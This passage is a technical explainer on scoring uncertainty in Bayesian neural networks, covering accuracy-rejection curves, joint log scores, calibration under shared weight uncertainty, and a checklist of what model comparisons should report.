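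Suppose model R answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, but its confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right. Model S answers only 60 correctly, but is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. S therefore has an error-detection AUROC of 1, and R has 0.5. The table shows each model's accuracy on the questions that remain after it refers the ones it is least confident about.

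| Share of questions referred | Accuracy of R | Accuracy of S |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | **95%** | 60% |
| 20% | **95%** | 75% |
| 40% | 95% | **100%** |

If each referral adds 0.2 to the total loss, the lowest loss with R is 5, reached by referring nothing. The lowest loss with S is 8, reached by referring its 40 wrong answers. At this rate, R is the better choice because it makes so few errors, even though its confidence is useless for detecting them.

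Ashukha's group recommends accuracy-rejection curves, which plot the same quantities as the table at every referral rate. Setting the share of referred cases is better than setting a confidence threshold, because an overconfident model would refer far fewer cases than a less confident one at the same threshold. The area under the curve gives a one-number summary, but it averages over referral rates a user may never choose.

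The objection doesn't apply to AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as newborns among adult patients, because every model has to separate the same two groups.

### Does the model know which data to collect?

All the scores so far evaluate predictions for one case at a time. They can't show whether a model is uncertain because the outcome is random or because the model lacks information, and only the second kind of uncertainty makes new data worth collecting.

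*The Neural Testbed* (2021) uses a coin to introduce the problem. Suppose one forecaster believes the coin is fair, while another believes it has either two heads or two tails but doesn't know which. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, so they get the same log score. But the first gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/1,024, and the second gives it 0.5. If the coin lands on heads ten times, their joint log losses are 6.93 and 0.69. They also disagree about the value of information, since the second expects one toss to reveal everything about the coin and the first expects it to reveal nothing.

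Bayesian networks can make joint predictions in the same way. For several inputs, the network multiplies the probabilities within each weight setting before averaging over the settings:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_\tau \mid x_1,\dots,x_\tau) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\prod_{i=1}^{\tau}p(y_i \mid x_i, w_s)$$

Suppose a Bayesian network averages two settings equally, one giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 on each of two inputs and the other giving it 0.1. The average probability of "yes" is 0.5 for each input, but the probability of "yes" on both is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. A single network that gave 0.5 for each input would give "yes" on both a probability of 0.25. After one "yes", the Bayesian network raises its probability of "yes" on the other input to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, while the single network stays at 0.5. The joint log score therefore rewards a model for what it would learn from some labels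 about others.

*The Neural Testbed* generates random classification problems from neural networks and scores methods on their predictions of one label at a time and of ten labels jointly. The methods differed clearly on ten labels, and those that did better on joint predictions also made better decisions.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) states two theorems about how log loss relates to the quality of decisions. The first shows that in some decision problems, a network can have a small log loss on single cases and still choose no better than at random. It shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. The second shows that a small joint log loss leads to nearly optimal decisions in any decision problem.

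*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) identifies several kinds of problem that need good joint predictions. One is choosing a combination of options whose outcomes depend on each other. Another is the multi-armed bandit, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns only about the option they chose. To do well, they must know which choices would be informative.

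A model with a good joint score still needs to be tested on the task itself. BLoB led many of the single-case comparisons of language models but did no better than dropout in active learning, and Yao and colleagues warn that active-learning results also depend on both the model and the inference. In *Priors Matter* (2025), Bayesian agents that learned simple video games did better with colder posteriors, even though cooling makes an agent understate its uncertainty. Good exploration on a task therefore doesn't prove that the posterior is faithful.

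### Can a correct Bayesian model be miscalibrated?

Shared uncertainty about the weights also affects calibration. Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, considers a model whose prior on a mean θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Given θ, outcomes are Gaussian with mean θ and variance 1, so the model forecasts a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Suppose θ is 0.5, which is quite plausible under the prior. Only 31% of outcomes then fall below the forecast's median, instead of 50%. More test data won't change this, because all the outcomes share the same θ.

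Gopal concludes that calibration error is the wrong test for Bayesian models and suggests posterior predictive checks instead. The procedure is to draw a single weight setting from the posterior, use it to simulate outcomes for the whole test set, and calculate the calibration error of the model's averaged forecasts on those outcomes. Repeating this many times gives the range of calibration errors to expect if the model is correct. If the error on the real outcomes is far outside that range, that is evidence against the model.

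Users who have to act on the forecasts still have a problem when the stated probabilities don't match the observed frequencies. Calibration error measures that mismatch correctly, but it can't show whether the model's probabilities were reasonable given the data it had.

### What should a comparison report?

*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) recommends reading ECE together with log loss and the Brier score. A comparison of Bayesian and non-Bayesian networks needs a few more items to show where any advantage comes from.

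| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Log score before and after temperature scaling, with paired standard errors | The first shows what a user gets without recalibration, and the second shows whether the lead survives it. |
| Accuracy, or RMSE for continuous outcomes | A network can have a better log score and still give more wrong answers. |
| Brier score, or CRPS | This shows whether the ranking by log score depends on a few very small probabilities. |
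| Debiased calibration error with several numbers of bins, and average confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error alone doesn't show whether a network is too confident or too cautious. |
| Average log score of the individual weight settings | Comparing this with the averaged prediction separates the gain from averaging from differences in training. |
| A tuned single network and a deep ensemble, with the labelled data and computation used by each method | Extra tuning, data or computation can look like a benefit of Bayesian inference. |
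| The number of weight draws, and the log score with twice as many | Too few draws lower the log score of a Bayesian network. |
| The same scores on changed data, without refitting the temperature | A ranking on familiar data may not hold elsewhere. |

Some claims need further evidence. Researchers who claim that a network improves decisions should report the expected loss at the relevant decision thresholds, or an accuracy-rejection curve if the network can abstain. If they claim that a network is good for choosing data, they should report a joint log score and, where possible, run a trial that uses the network to choose data. If they claim that a method approximates the posterior better, they should measure the approximation's distance from a reference posterior, at least on a network small enough for one to be computed.
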